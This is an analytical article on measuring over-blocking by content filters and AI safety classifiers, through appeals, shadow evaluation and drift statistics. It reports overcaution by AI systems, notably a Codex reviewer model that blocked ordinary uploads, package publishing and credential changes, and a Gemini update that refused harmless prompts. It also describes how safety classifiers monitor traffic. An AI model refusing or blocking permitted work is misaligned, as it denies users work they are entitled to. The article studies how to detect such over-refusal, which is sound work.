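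The operator can never be quite certain that the posts are all harmless. Even if a check of 1,000 posts finds no violations, the true share could be as high as about 0.3%. A filter that catches 90% of violations would then correctly block up to 0.27% of the traffic, more than the false-positive rate in many of the examples so far. A steady share of violations would do little harm, because the operator is looking for a rise, but the share can jump if attackers take over a trusted account. Posts from large organisations are also unusually bland. To find posts closer to the line between allowed and prohibited, the team picked 1,000 that Bluesky had not moderated but that closely resembled ones it had, and 34.6% of them broke the rules.

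## What do user appeals and complaints show, and what do they hide?

An appeal is a user's claim that the filter wrongly blocked something they sent. Appeals can therefore cover requests that the operator didn't think to include in canary prompts. Large platforms receive millions of appeals, but many wrongly blocked users never appeal, and the share who do can change for reasons unrelated to the filter.

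### From notice to reinstatement

Meta's *Appealed content* (2022) describes the appeals process on Facebook and Instagram. When Meta removes a post, it notifies the user, who can accept the decision or ask for another review while the post stays hidden. If the new reviewer agrees with the removal, the post stays down. If not, a second reviewer makes the final decision. Both reviewers must therefore find no violation before Meta reinstates the post. If each of them independently recognises a wrong removal 90% of the time, Meta will reinstate only 81% of the wrongly removed posts that users appeal.

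The overturn rate, the share of appeals that end in a reversal, is not an error rate. Meta warns that appeals do not indicate how accurate its decisions are, because people appeal for many reasons. The number of restored posts is not a count of mistakes either. According to Meta's *Restored content* (2022), a single appeal can restore every copy of a post, and Meta restores some posts that nobody appealed. It also restores posts whose links were malicious when it removed them but have since become safe.

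### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, lets users complain to the platform about a moderation decision free of charge. They can also take the dispute to an independent out-of-court body, whose decisions are not binding. The largest platforms must report the outcomes every six months. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles their reports for the second half of 2025.

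| Service | Complaints | Fully or partly reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| SHEIN | 0.51 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.43 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.13 million | 11.8% |

Together, all the large platforms that disclosed outcomes reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. Over the Digital Services Act's first two years, 30% of 165 million complaints led to a reversal, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

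TikTok's filter may not be five times worse than YouTube's, because YouTube may receive more hopeless complaints. YouTube accounted for 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions that platforms imposed on users for filing "manifestly unfounded" complaints. The totals also include complaints from people who reported a post and were told it could stay up. When a platform reverses one of those decisions, it admits that it missed a violation, which is the opposite of over-refusal. An operator looking for over-refusal should therefore count only complaints about blocks.

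Out-of-court figures need even more care. Maynard found that 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes decided in that half-year went against the platform. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) suggests that default wins are one reason. The centre made more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, and about 88% favoured the user. But in 72% of all cases, the user won by default because the platform never supplied the content. When the centre's staff could read the content, they overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions. For removed posts, the figure was 52%, based on fewer than 600 cases.

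The overturn rate in reviewed cases has since risen to about three quarters, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), which covers October 2025 to September 2026. Platforms may have become less accurate, but a change in the mix of disputes could also explain the increase. In the earlier report, the overturn rate was 43% for posts removed as harassment and 80% for alleged scams that platforms had left up. A larger share of scam complaints would therefore raise the average even if every platform made decisions as before.

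### From wrong blocks to overturned appeals

A wrong block becomes an overturned appeal only if the user appeals and the reviewer then reverses the decision. So, leaving aside correct blocks that a reviewer reverses by mistake,

overturned appeals = wrong blocks × chance that a wrongly blocked user appeals × chance that the reviewer reverses

The filter from the first section blocked 10,000 requests in both January and June, while its wrong blocks rose from 1,900 to 5,500. Suppose reviewers never make mistakes, but the share of wrongly blocked users who appeal drops from 5% to 2%.

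| | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong blocks | 1,900 | 5,500 | +189% |
| Share of wrongly blocked users who appeal | 5% | 2% | −60% |
| Overturned appeals | 95 | 110 | +16% |

Wrong blocks have nearly tripled, but overturned appeals have risen by only 15, a difference that chance could easily produce between two months. If the appeal rate had fallen to 1.7%, overturned appeals would not have risen at all.

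The overturn rate can hide the change too, because it also depends on how many rightly blocked users appeal. Suppose 1% of them appeal in January and 2% in June. That adds 81 unsuccessful appeals in January and 90 in June, so the overturn rate rises only from 54% to 55%, while the share of blocks that were wrong rises from 19% to 55%. The two figures match in June only because wrongly and rightly blocked users happened to appeal at the same rate that month.

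The chance of reversal can change too. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that people who lost their accounts by mistake could often appeal only to more AI. An automated reviewer that resembles the original filter tends to repeat its mistakes. If the chance of reversal fell from 90% to 45%, successful appeals would halve, and the filter would seem to have improved.

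Human reviewers can also become less reliable. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) summarises a Guardian report in which one unnamed Meta employee said cuts had at times shrunk some moderation teams by half or two thirds. An operator can check its reviewers by slipping old cases with known answers into their queue and counting how many they get right.

### Why people appeal more or less often

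Small changes to an interface can have a large effect on appeals. If a redesign moves the appeal button from the notice to a settings page, fewer people will find it. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the European Commission's preliminary finding that Meta's mechanisms for challenging decisions do not comply with the Digital Services Act.

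The number of appeals also depends on who is allowed to appeal. Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, and they quickly became its largest category. That increase reflects the new eligibility rule and isn't evidence that platforms had begun suspending more accounts. Campaigns can also increase appeals. The Centre received more than 3,000 disputes in March 2026, its busiest month in the year to that date, which it credits to "strong engagement from user groups". News coverage of wrongful bans could also prompt appeals from people who would otherwise have given up.

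Fatigue has the opposite effect, because people who have learned that appeals achieve little are less likely to file another. Every week, the Centre hears from frustrated users who won by default after the platform failed to send the content. Creep is especially hard to detect from appeals because it can cause this fatigue. A user may complain if a filter blocks their harmless requests once a year, but stop bothering if it blocks them every day. The rise in wrong blocks could therefore have caused the fall from 5% to 2% in the example.

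Some groups rarely appeal. The Centre reviews content in most EU languages, but its forms come in only seven, so a Greek or Romanian speaker has to complain in a foreign language. Suppose 10% of French speakers appeal wrong blocks but only 1% of Greek speakers do. A thousand extra wrong blocks in each language would then produce 100 more appeals from French speakers but only 10 from Greek speakers. A filter that became stricter only in Greek might never trigger an alarm based on appeal counts.

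### What the reported error rates measure

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act also requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated systems. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, warned that this wording would let each platform choose its own test data and the most flattering measure. Literal accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, makes a system look especially good when violations are rare.

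In June, the filter in the example receives a million requests, 5,000 of which are violations. It misses 500 of the violations and wrongly blocks 5,500 harmless requests, so it makes 6,000 mistakes and its accuracy is 99.4%. A filter that blocked nothing would make 5,000 mistakes, and its accuracy would be 99.5%.

Wei and colleagues proposed that platforms report recall, which is the detection rate, and precision, which is the share of blocks that are correct. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which has governed these reports since July 2025, requires platforms to give the accuracy, precision and recall of each automated system and describe how they calculated these figures. It lists the false-positive rate only among further measures that platforms may mention in a text field.

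TikTok's published figures illustrate how a moderation system can have a low error rate but a high reversal rate on appeal. Global Dating Insights reported that TikTok's systems handled 93.8% of violating content without human review, and that later checks confirmed 97.6% of these automated decisions. Yet TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of the complaints it received. At a 2.4% error rate, a million automated removals would include 24,000 mistakes. If 12,000 of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appealed, along with 14,000 of the 976,000 whose posts did break the rules, a perfect reviewer would reverse 46% of the appeals.

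The 97.6% figure is informative only if TikTok rechecked a representative sample. An operator could instead count every block as correct unless a user successfully appealed it. By that method, the example filter's calculated error rate for June would be 1.1%, even though 55% of its blocks were wrong.

The Act also created a public database where platforms submit a statement of reasons for each restriction. Outsiders can use it to count restrictions but not to judge whether they were correct. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, note that earlier studies found limited reporting by platforms and too little information about the moderated content. Bluesky publishes a log of its moderation labels, and outsiders can retrieve many of the posts. Without relying on appeals, the team read 1,000 labelled posts and agreed with 83.7% of the labels,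 which puts the share of wrong labels at about 16%.

### Meta's count of its own mistakes

In January 2025, Meta announced changes meant to allow more speech and reduce mistaken removals. It then reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by roughly 50% between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Meta did not explain how it calculated this, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. By August the reduction had passed 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

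The digital-rights group SMEX objected that mistakes fell partly because Meta enforced its rules less proactively. A platform that removes fewer posts will usually remove fewer harmless ones, and Facebook's worldwide spam removals dropped from 730 million to 366 million in the same period. If wrong removals halve while people post as much as before, the false-positive rate halves too, whatever the reason. But Meta may have achieved this by letting more violations through, not by getting better at telling them from harmless posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) recorded falls in both appealed and restored content, but this doesn't settle the question, because fewer removals would have reduced both anyway.

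Meta later began publishing an estimate that doesn't depend on appeals. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers label samples of the content the company has acted on, whether or not the user complained. For some samples, two people judge each item and a third breaks ties.

| Period | Precision on Facebook | Precision on Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | More than 90% | More than 87% |
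| End of first half of 2026 | About 91% | About 92% |

The 2025 figures come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and the later ones from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta reported that in the third quarter of 2025 about one removal in ten was wrong, and that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, counts more than 36.5 million wrongly removed items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Users produced "hundreds of billions" of items that quarter. If that means at least 200 billion, Meta wrongly removed about 0.03% of them or less. Since nearly all posts are harmless, this percentage is close to the false-positive rate, while the one-in-ten figure is the wrong-block share.

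These averages can hide high error rates in small categories. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) notes that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam items a quarter but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. Suppose it removed 300 million items as spam with 93% precision and 10 million for violence with 50% precision. Overall precision would be almost 92%, although half of the removals for violence were mistakes. Meta therefore measures precision for each violation type before adding up the wrong removals.

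Rounding and long reporting periods hide smaller changes. If precision slips from 91% to 90%, wrong removals rise by 11% at the same volume. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug had more than doubled false positives for a "very brief period" in late 2025. If false positives had exactly doubled for one week, the quarterly total would have risen by only about 8%.

Meta has since moved more of its moderation to AI, and it told the Guardian that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans, according to Bot Mutiny. "Mistakes" could mean wrong removals, missed violations or both. One employee said that AI can make mistakes on a larger scale because it works faster than people. If the 13% refers to the error rate per decision, the new systems would make more mistakes in total than the humans they replaced once they made over about 15% more decisions.

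### Repairing the appeals signal

The simplest fix is to review a random sample of blocks that nobody appealed. In the example, the share of unappealed blocks that are wrong rises from about 18% in January to 55% in June. A reviewer who read 200 each month would expect to find about 37 mistakes in January and 110 in June, a difference far too large to be chance. Overturned appeals barely changed over the same period. The sample also has to include blocks from groups and languages that produce few appeals, or it will miss the same mistakes that appeals do.

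An operator can also ask randomly chosen users about their blocks. If it asked 1,000 of June's 10,000 blocked users, about 550 of them would have been wrongly blocked. Even if only 30% of those replied, it would hear about 165 wrong blocks, more than the 110 it learned of through appeals. The operator decides how many people to ask, so a campaign or a news story can't increase the number of prompts, but it can still affect who answers. Someone also has to check the replies, because some users have a reason to lie. A bank can ask a customer whether a blocked payment was genuine, but a person trying to get malware out of a chatbot has a reason to call the request harmless.

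Operators can weight overturned appeals to try to correct for differences in how often users appeal. If an operator estimates that 20% of wrongly blocked professional users appeal but only 1% of wrongly blocked casual users do, each overturned appeal represents five wrong blocks among professionals or 100 among casual users. Sixty overturned appeals from professionals and 30 from casual users would then imply 300 + 3,000 = 3,300 wrong blocks. This total depends heavily on the estimated appeal rate for casual users. If that rate were 0.5%, the total would be 6,300. Weighting also can't estimate wrong blocks in a group that never appeals.

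Operators can also easily use the wrong probability. The formula needs the appeal rate among wrongly blocked users, but an operator's logs give only the rate among all blocked users. In January these were 5% and 1.76%. Dividing the 95 overturned appeals by 5% gives the correct 1,900 wrong blocks, while using 1.76% gives about 5,400. To learn the right rate, the operator has to review a random sample of all blocks and see how many of the wrong ones were appealed. That sample already gives the share of blocks that were wrong, so weighting is mainly useful for extending the estimate to days or topics with too few reviewed blocks, as long as appeal habits haven't changed since the sample.

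### Signals from AI products

Chatbots seldom let users formally appeal a single refusal, so operators rely on weaker signals such as feedback buttons. These have the same selection problem as appeals, and a thumbs-down may be a reaction to a dull answer rather than a wrongful refusal.

Operators can look for possible wrong blocks without relying on user reports by recording when someone rephrases a blocked request within a minute. But attackers rephrase too, and probably more persistently. If 40% of wrongly blocked users and 60% of correctly blocked users tried again, retries would fall by 13%, from 5,620 for January's blocks to 4,900 for June's, even though wrong blocks nearly tripled.

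How a filter responds also affects what users do next. After a fallback, as on Claude Fable 5, the user still gets an answer and may see no reason to rephrase. Abandonment, where the user leaves after a block, is just as ambiguous, because people also leave when they have what they came for. To interpret it, an operator would need to compare blocked sessions with similar unblocked ones.

Public complaints can at least point to a sudden change. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) describes the reaction to an update of Google's Gemini app in late August 2026. The release notes listed no change to the filters, but users on Google's support forum complained of blocked fiction and roleplay. One reported that the app treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. The app's Google Play rating fell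 from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed.

These are unverified reports from people who chose to complain. The timing suggests that something changed with the update, and the Markdown question would make a good canary prompt. But a star rating reflects everything users dislike about an app, and it can keep falling because earlier complaints attract more. A forum thread also doesn't show how many harmless requests went through. Developers' posts on public issue trackers usually contain more technical detail, but they also come only from people willing to write them.

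This evidence includes no study of whether ratings, complaints, retries or abandonment rise and fall with wrong blocks. An operator can test this on its own logs by reviewing a random sample of blocks and comparing how often the wrong ones and the right ones led to a retry, a thumbs-down or an abandoned session. If wrong blocks led to retries twice as often as right ones, a rise in the retry rate would be some evidence of creep. The operator would have to repeat the comparison regularly, because users' habits after a block can change, just as appeal rates do.

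## What does running a second filter in the shadow show?

Appeals cover only the blocks that users contest. An operator can get a verdict on every request through shadow evaluation, which runs a second filter on the same live traffic without letting its verdicts affect users.

The system sends a copy of each request to both the live filter and the shadow filter, but only the live filter decides what the user gets. The system logs both verdicts along with each filter's version, threshold and score, and a reviewer later reads a sample of the requests on which the filters disagreed. An operator can use this to test a new version before release, to compare today's filter with a frozen earlier version, or to have a stronger model recheck the requests that the live filter blocked.

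The second filter costs money to run. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a pair of classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost of one of Anthropic's Claude models. Running a similar pair in the shadow on a random 5% of traffic would add only about 1.2%, and both filters would still judge 50,000 of every million requests.

### Only the disagreements need labels

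Suppose an operator runs January's filter in the shadow of June's. The traffic contains H harmless requests. Both filters block A of them, only June's filter blocks another B, and only January's filter blocks another C. The false-positive rates are then

January's filter: (A + C) / H

June's filter: (A + B) / H

Subtracting one from the other removes A:

change in false-positive rate = (B − C) / H

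or, in words, the harmless requests newly blocked minus the harmless requests newly allowed, divided by all harmless requests. Mistakes that both filters make cancel out, so nobody has to find them.

Take a million requests, of which January's filter would block 10,000 and June's filter blocks 13,600.

| Verdicts | Requests | Harmless requests among them |
|---|---|---|
| Both filters allow | 986,200 | Not needed |
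| Both filters block | 9,800 | Not needed |
| Newly blocked | 3,800 | About 3,610 (95% of a labelled sample) |
| Newly allowed | 200 | About 120 (60% of a labelled sample) |

June's filter wrongly blocks about 3,490 more requests than January's would have. If 0.9% of requests are harmful, 991,000 are harmless, so the false-positive rate is 0.35 percentage points higher. The operator doesn't need to know the share of harmful requests precisely, because even at 5% the increase would be 0.37 points.

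According to the same labels, June's filter blocks about 190 violations that January's would have allowed, and it allows about 80 that January's would have blocked. It therefore catches about 110 more violations, but adds roughly 32 wrong blocks for each.

This takes few labels. If reviewers read all 200 newly allowed requests and a random 200 of the newly blocked ones, the 95% interval for the increase runs from about 0.34 to 0.36 percentage points. A random 400 requests from the whole million would include only one or two on which the filters disagree.

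In this example the two block rates differ by 0.36 points, which alone would have been nearly the right answer. But block rates can also mislead: if June's filter had newly blocked 2,000 harmless requests and newly allowed 2,000 violations, its block rate would match January's while its false-positive rate was 0.2 points higher. Some developers match block rates on purpose. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several classifiers so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Classifiers matched this way block the same number of those conversations, so only their disagreements can show which one makes more mistakes.

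Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose tracking the share of requests on which consecutive versions of a system choose different outcomes, such as answering, abstaining or escalating. That share is 0.4% in the example. They point out that a difference isn't necessarily a failure, because the update may have improved the outcome. The share also doesn't show whether the new version blocks more or fewer requests. It would still be 0.4% if June's filter had newly allowed 3,800 requests and newly blocked 200.

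If the filters sample their verdicts, some disagreements are only noise, so the operator should run one version twice and count how often the two runs disagree. On average, this noise adds equally to the number of newly blocked and newly allowed requests, so it cancels out of the difference between the two counts, but it gives reviewers more disagreements to read.

### A frozen filter as a fixed point

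An operator that compares each new version only with the one it replaces can approve a long series of small increases in wrong blocks. In the earlier example, ten patches each added 0.02 percentage points to the false-positive rate. Each comparison would show about 200 extra wrong blocks per million requests, which might seem acceptable for closing a bypass. Comparing the tenth patch with a reference filter frozen before the first would show the full increase of about 2,000 per million.

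Shadow evaluation is far more sensitive than fresh sets of canary prompts because live traffic already provides a large sample, and reviewers only have to read a few hundred cases where the two filters disagree.

An operator can also use a frozen copy of the filter to separate the effects of changes in the filter from the effects of changes in traffic. Suppose the live filter blocked 1.00% of requests in January, when the operator froze a copy, and blocks 1.36% in June.

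| What changed | Live filter in June | Frozen filter in June |
|---|---|---|
| Only the filter | 1.36% | 1.00% |
| Only the traffic | 1.36% | 1.36% |
| Both | 1.36% | 1.18%, for example |

If only the traffic changed, the two filters agree on every request. The operator then knows that no update caused the rise in blocks, but not whether the extra blocks are attacks or mistakes. In the first section's example, where security questions make up a growing share of traffic, the filters would agree, and reviewers would have to read a sample of the blocks to find out how many were mistakes.

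When the filter and the traffic both change, an update's effect depends on the traffic. Suppose that in the same example an update doubles the share of harmless security questions that the filter blocks, from 5% to 10%, while security questions grow from 1% to 3% of harmless traffic.

| False-positive rate | January traffic | June traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen filter | 0.149% | 0.247% |
| Updated filter | 0.199% | 0.397% |

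The update adds 0.05 points on January's traffic but 0.15 points on June's. An operator that tested it on stored January requests would underestimate its effect on June's users by a factor of three.

Freezing a filter means keeping everything that affects its verdicts, including the threshold, the policy prompt, the software that prepares the text and any underlying model. This can be awkward when the filter depends on the model it guards. The first stage of Cunningham and colleagues' system is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the internal activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. An operator who replaced Sonnet 4.5 would have to keep running it to continue using the probe as a reference.

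### A stronger model as second reader

A frozen filter measures how much the false-positive rate has changed but not how high it was to begin with. To estimate the level, an operator can have a stronger model re-read the blocked requests with the current policy in its prompt. At a block rate of 1%, that means re-reading only 10,000 requests in a million. If the stronger model would have allowed 1,900 of them, the estimated wrong-block share is 19%. These verdicts are proxy labels, though, and can be biased in ways that only human labels would reveal.

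Some systems run the second filter before they block anything. In the design by Cunningham and colleagues, a probe screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The system combines the two scores and flags 0.05% of all queries, so fewer than one in 100 escalated exchanges ends in a flag. The operator can record the exchanges that were escalated but not flagged without running anything extra. If escalations rose to 8% while final flags stayed at 0.05%, either the probe or the traffic would have changed, and the operator could investigate before users noticed anything.

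### Anthropic's refusal rates on real traffic

Anthropic has published refusal rates on real traffic for two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop people getting help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic generates their training data from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content, hence the name.

An early prototype of the classifiers refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of allowed content and readjusted the thresholds, among other changes. They tested a version covering chemical weapons on 5,000 randomly sampled conversations from free and paying users. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The test apparently didn't block any live users, since it ran on a sampled dataset.

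Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the work, described the increase as not statistically significant. The error bars treat the guarded and unguarded systems as separate samples. If both systems processed the same 5,000 conversations, a paired test would be much more sensitive. If there were 19 new refusals and none reversed, the probability of a result this one-sided arising by chance would be about one in 260,000. The evidence would be weaker if 19 were the net change, with some refusals appearing and others disappearing because the model's answers varied between runs.

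Cunningham and colleagues tested the successor on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in what they call a shadow deployment. It flagged 0.05% of queries, but they don't report the total number of queries. It is also unclear whether the successor was blocking queries during the test. A shadow deployment shouldn't refuse anything, but they define the flag rate as the proportion of queries refused, and a caption in their appendix describes refusal rates from the first week after deployment.

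| | First generation | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 0.38 points more refusals | 0.05% flagged |
| Unit | Conversations | Queries |
| Sample size | 5,000 | Not reported |
| Was blocking live? | Apparently not | Unclear |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents this as an 87% drop, but a rate per conversation is not comparable with a rate per query. If conversations had seven or eight queries each, and blocks were independent, blocking 0.05% of queries would also affect about 0.38% of conversations. Cunningham and colleagues also measured their own implementation of the first-generation design, which refused 0.073% of production queries. Against that figure, the drop is about 32%. Even this comparison involves different Claude models, and therefore probably different traffic. Running the older classifiers in the shadow on the same December queries would have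 removed that problem.

The published figures are refusal rates, but both papers treat them as evidence about false positives. For another version of the classifiers, Sharma and colleagues call a 1.74% rate on production traffic a false-positive rate. Anthropic's summary of the successor describes the 0.38% and 0.05% as rates for "harmless queries", although the papers counted all the traffic they sampled.

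Like any block rate, these figures only give an upper limit on the false-positive rate. As long as violations are rare, the successor's false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, but it would be 0.01% if 400 of every 500 flagged queries were real violations. For the first-generation test, a reviewer could tell how many of the 19 or so extra refusals were mistakes by reading them.

The averages also don't show differences between users. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in false positives on chemistry-related questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, used alone, flagged more benign scientific requests than the larger classifiers did.

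### The Codex reviewer, July 2026

Changing a reviewer model's prompt can suddenly change its verdicts. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, provides an example. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment on the user's computer, and needs approval to act outside it. Since April 2026, users have been able to leave that decision to Auto-review, a separate model with its own policy prompt.

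Before the release, OpenAI compared the reviewer's verdicts with decisions users had already made in a sample of the company's own Codex sessions from March. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions users had approved. If the users were always right, the other 0.9% were false positives. But the team notes that tired or inexpert users approve commands they don't fully understand, so some of those rejections may have been correct. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer and it denied seven.

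OpenAI released version 0.144.0 of Codex's command-line tool on 9 July, a date that Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026) also gives. According to a blog post, *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, the release changed the reviewer's prompt, and the reviewer then treated ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft and blocked developers from publishing software packages and replacing old credentials. Version 0.144.2 restored the old reviewer four days later. The post quotes OpenAI's release note, which attributes the change to "rolling back a prompting regression". The note supports the post's account of the rollback and its cause, but the post is the only source for the examples of blocked actions.

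A shadow run of the new prompt would have exposed such blocks before the release. Suppose 36 of the 720 reviewed actions were uploads to private repositories, and the new prompt denied half. That would add 18 denials for the same command to the previous seven. A reviewer who sorted the disagreements by command would find the pattern in minutes, and could do the same for package publishing and credential changes. Some of the newly denied uploads might be real theft, so someone would still have to check who owned each repository.

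The test would have to cover more than the prompt, because version 0.144.2 also restored the previous request format and tool behaviour, either of which could have affected the verdicts. Ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous actions to show whether the new prompt caught more of them, so Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases to measure detection.

Complaints alone would have been harder to interpret because, in the same months, Codex users were also complaining about a separate classifier for cybersecurity risks, which could hide a reply or send the request to a weaker model. A shadow comparison of the two reviewer prompts would have excluded that classifier's mistakes.

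### Where shadow comparisons fall short

Logged traffic doesn't show what would have happened after a block. When the Codex reviewer denies an action, it gives the agent a reason, and Trębacz and colleagues report that in more than half of cases the agent then finds an acceptable alternative. But according to OpenAI's documentation, Codex stops its current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten within the last 50 reviews. If denials were independent, raising the denial rate from 1% to 10% would make any three consecutive reviews a thousand times more likely to all end in denial. In a shadow run, the agent never receives the denials, so the operator can't tell whether it would have found an alternative or stopped.

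Chat logs have the same problem. If a shadow filter flags the third message in a conversation, the user doesn't know and carries on, and the filter may flag every later message because the third one is still in the context. A live block might have ended the conversation there. Counting only the first flag in each conversation avoids inflating the total, but it can't show whether the user would have rephrased, left or started again after a block.

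When the live filter blocks a request that the shadow filter seems to allow, the comparison is incomplete because the conversation has already stopped. Many filters read the model's reply as it appears. If the live filter cuts the reply short, the shadow filter receives only the beginning, and it might have flagged the rest. The operator can generate the missing text later, but can learn how users would have continued only by releasing some blocked requests at random.

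Errors that both filters share never appear as disagreements. If the live filter and the reference filter both use an outdated list of copyrighted novels, both will block requests for a book that has entered the public domain. A second filter with a different design may help. When Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on jailbreak attempts, a probe's scores correlated less with a larger classifier's scores than two larger classifiers' scores did with each other. They did not test whether this holds for harmless requests.

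A frozen filter also becomes outdated when the policy changes. In September 2026 Anthropic began allowing Fable 5 to look for software vulnerabilities. A reference filter frozen in August would still block those requests, and under the new policy each one would count as harmless and newly allowed. In a net count, 500 of them would cancel out 500 new wrong blocks on chemistry questions. The operator should count disagreements separately for each topic and freeze a new reference whenever the policy changes, running the old one alongside it for a few weeks.

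Privacy rules limit how much of this an operator can do with stored conversations. The European Union's main data protection law, for example, forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. Sending blocked requests to another company's model can also raise privacy problems, and Abbas and colleagues treat both storage and outside processing as exposure that a deployment should cap. An operator can run both filters as each request arrives, keep only the verdicts and scores, and store the text of a small sample of disagreements until someone has labelled them. However, it can't run a later filter on conversations it has already deleted.

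## Which distribution-shift statistics notice the drift, and which miss it?

Shadow evaluation requires a second filter and access to live requests. It is simpler to compare the filter's own logs from two periods, such as January and June, and test whether they differ by more than chance would explain. This requires no labels, and an operator that has deleted the text of old requests can still compare their scores and verdicts. But these statistics respond to any kind of change, and a rise in wrong blocks may be one of the smallest changes in the logs.

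### What an operator can compare

An operator without labels can still monitor the requests, their embeddings, the filter's scores and its verdict counts. An embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar numbers. The reason the filter is making more mistakes determines which of these four will change.

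| Cause of the extra wrong blocks | Requests and embeddings | Scores | Block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator lowers the threshold | Same | Same | Rises |
| A retrained classifier scores some harmless requests higher | Same | Change | Rises |
| Users ask more questions that the filter handles badly | Change | Change | Usually rises |
| The policy now allows something the filter still blocks | Same | Same | Same |

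An operator who monitored only embeddings would miss every update to the filter, and one who monitored only scores would miss a lowered threshold. Concept shift, as with the public-domain novel, leaves all four statistics unchanged. Replacing the model that computes the embeddings changes all of them, even when nothing else has changed.

### Three measures of change

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If F(s) is the share of requests that score s or less, then

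D = max over s of |F_January(s) − F_June(s)|

The population stability index (PSI) divides the scores into bins. If a bin holds a share q of January's requests and p of June's, then

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

where the sum runs over all the bins. Banks use PSI to check whether today's loan applicants still resemble those on whom they built a credit model.

In the table below, the filter blocks requests that score 0.8 or more. The stricter filter has pushed 0.36% of all requests over the threshold, and all of those are harmless. In the last column, users ask more medical questions, which score between 0.2 and 0.5, so the filter allows them all.

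| Score | January | June, stricter filter | June, more medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 7% | 7% | 27% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 2% | 1.64% | 2% |
| 0.8 to 1 (blocked) | 1% | 1.36% | 1% |
| KS distance from January, at the bin edges | | 0.0036 | 0.20 |
| PSI against January | | 0.0018 | 0.32 |

The medical questions cause no extra blocks, but they produce a KS distance more than 50 times that of the stricter filter and a PSI more than 170 times as large.

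Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) works on embeddings, where there is no single scale to sort by. It uses a measure of similarity between two embeddings x and y,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Then

MMD² = average similarity within January + average similarity within June − 2 × average similarity between the months

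If pairs of requests from the same month have an average similarity of 0.30, and pairs from different months 0.29, then MMD² is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.29 = 0.02. To find out whether 0.02 could be due to chance, the operator shuffles the requests between the two months many times and recalculates MMD² after each shuffle.

### Why a rise in wrong blocks barely registers

Suppose the false-positive rate rises from 0.19% to 0.55% while harmful traffic stays the same, so that the block rate goes from 1.0% to 1.36%. If the newly blocked requests were already scoring just below the threshold, the score distribution moves by only 0.0036. With n requests in each period, a KS distance is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds

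1.358 × √(2/n)

The operator would need about 285,000 requests per period for 0.0036 to exceed this threshold. Comparing the two block rates directly requires about 14,000 requests per period for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If the observed rise were exactly 0.36 percentage points, about 7,000 requests per period would make it statistically significant.

The KS test is so much weaker because its critical value allows for chance gaps anywhere on the score scale. The share of requests below the median score varies by chance about five times as much as the share below a threshold that only 1% of requests reach. If a retrained classifier raised the scores of most harmless requests, the gap would be larger and the test would detect it sooner.

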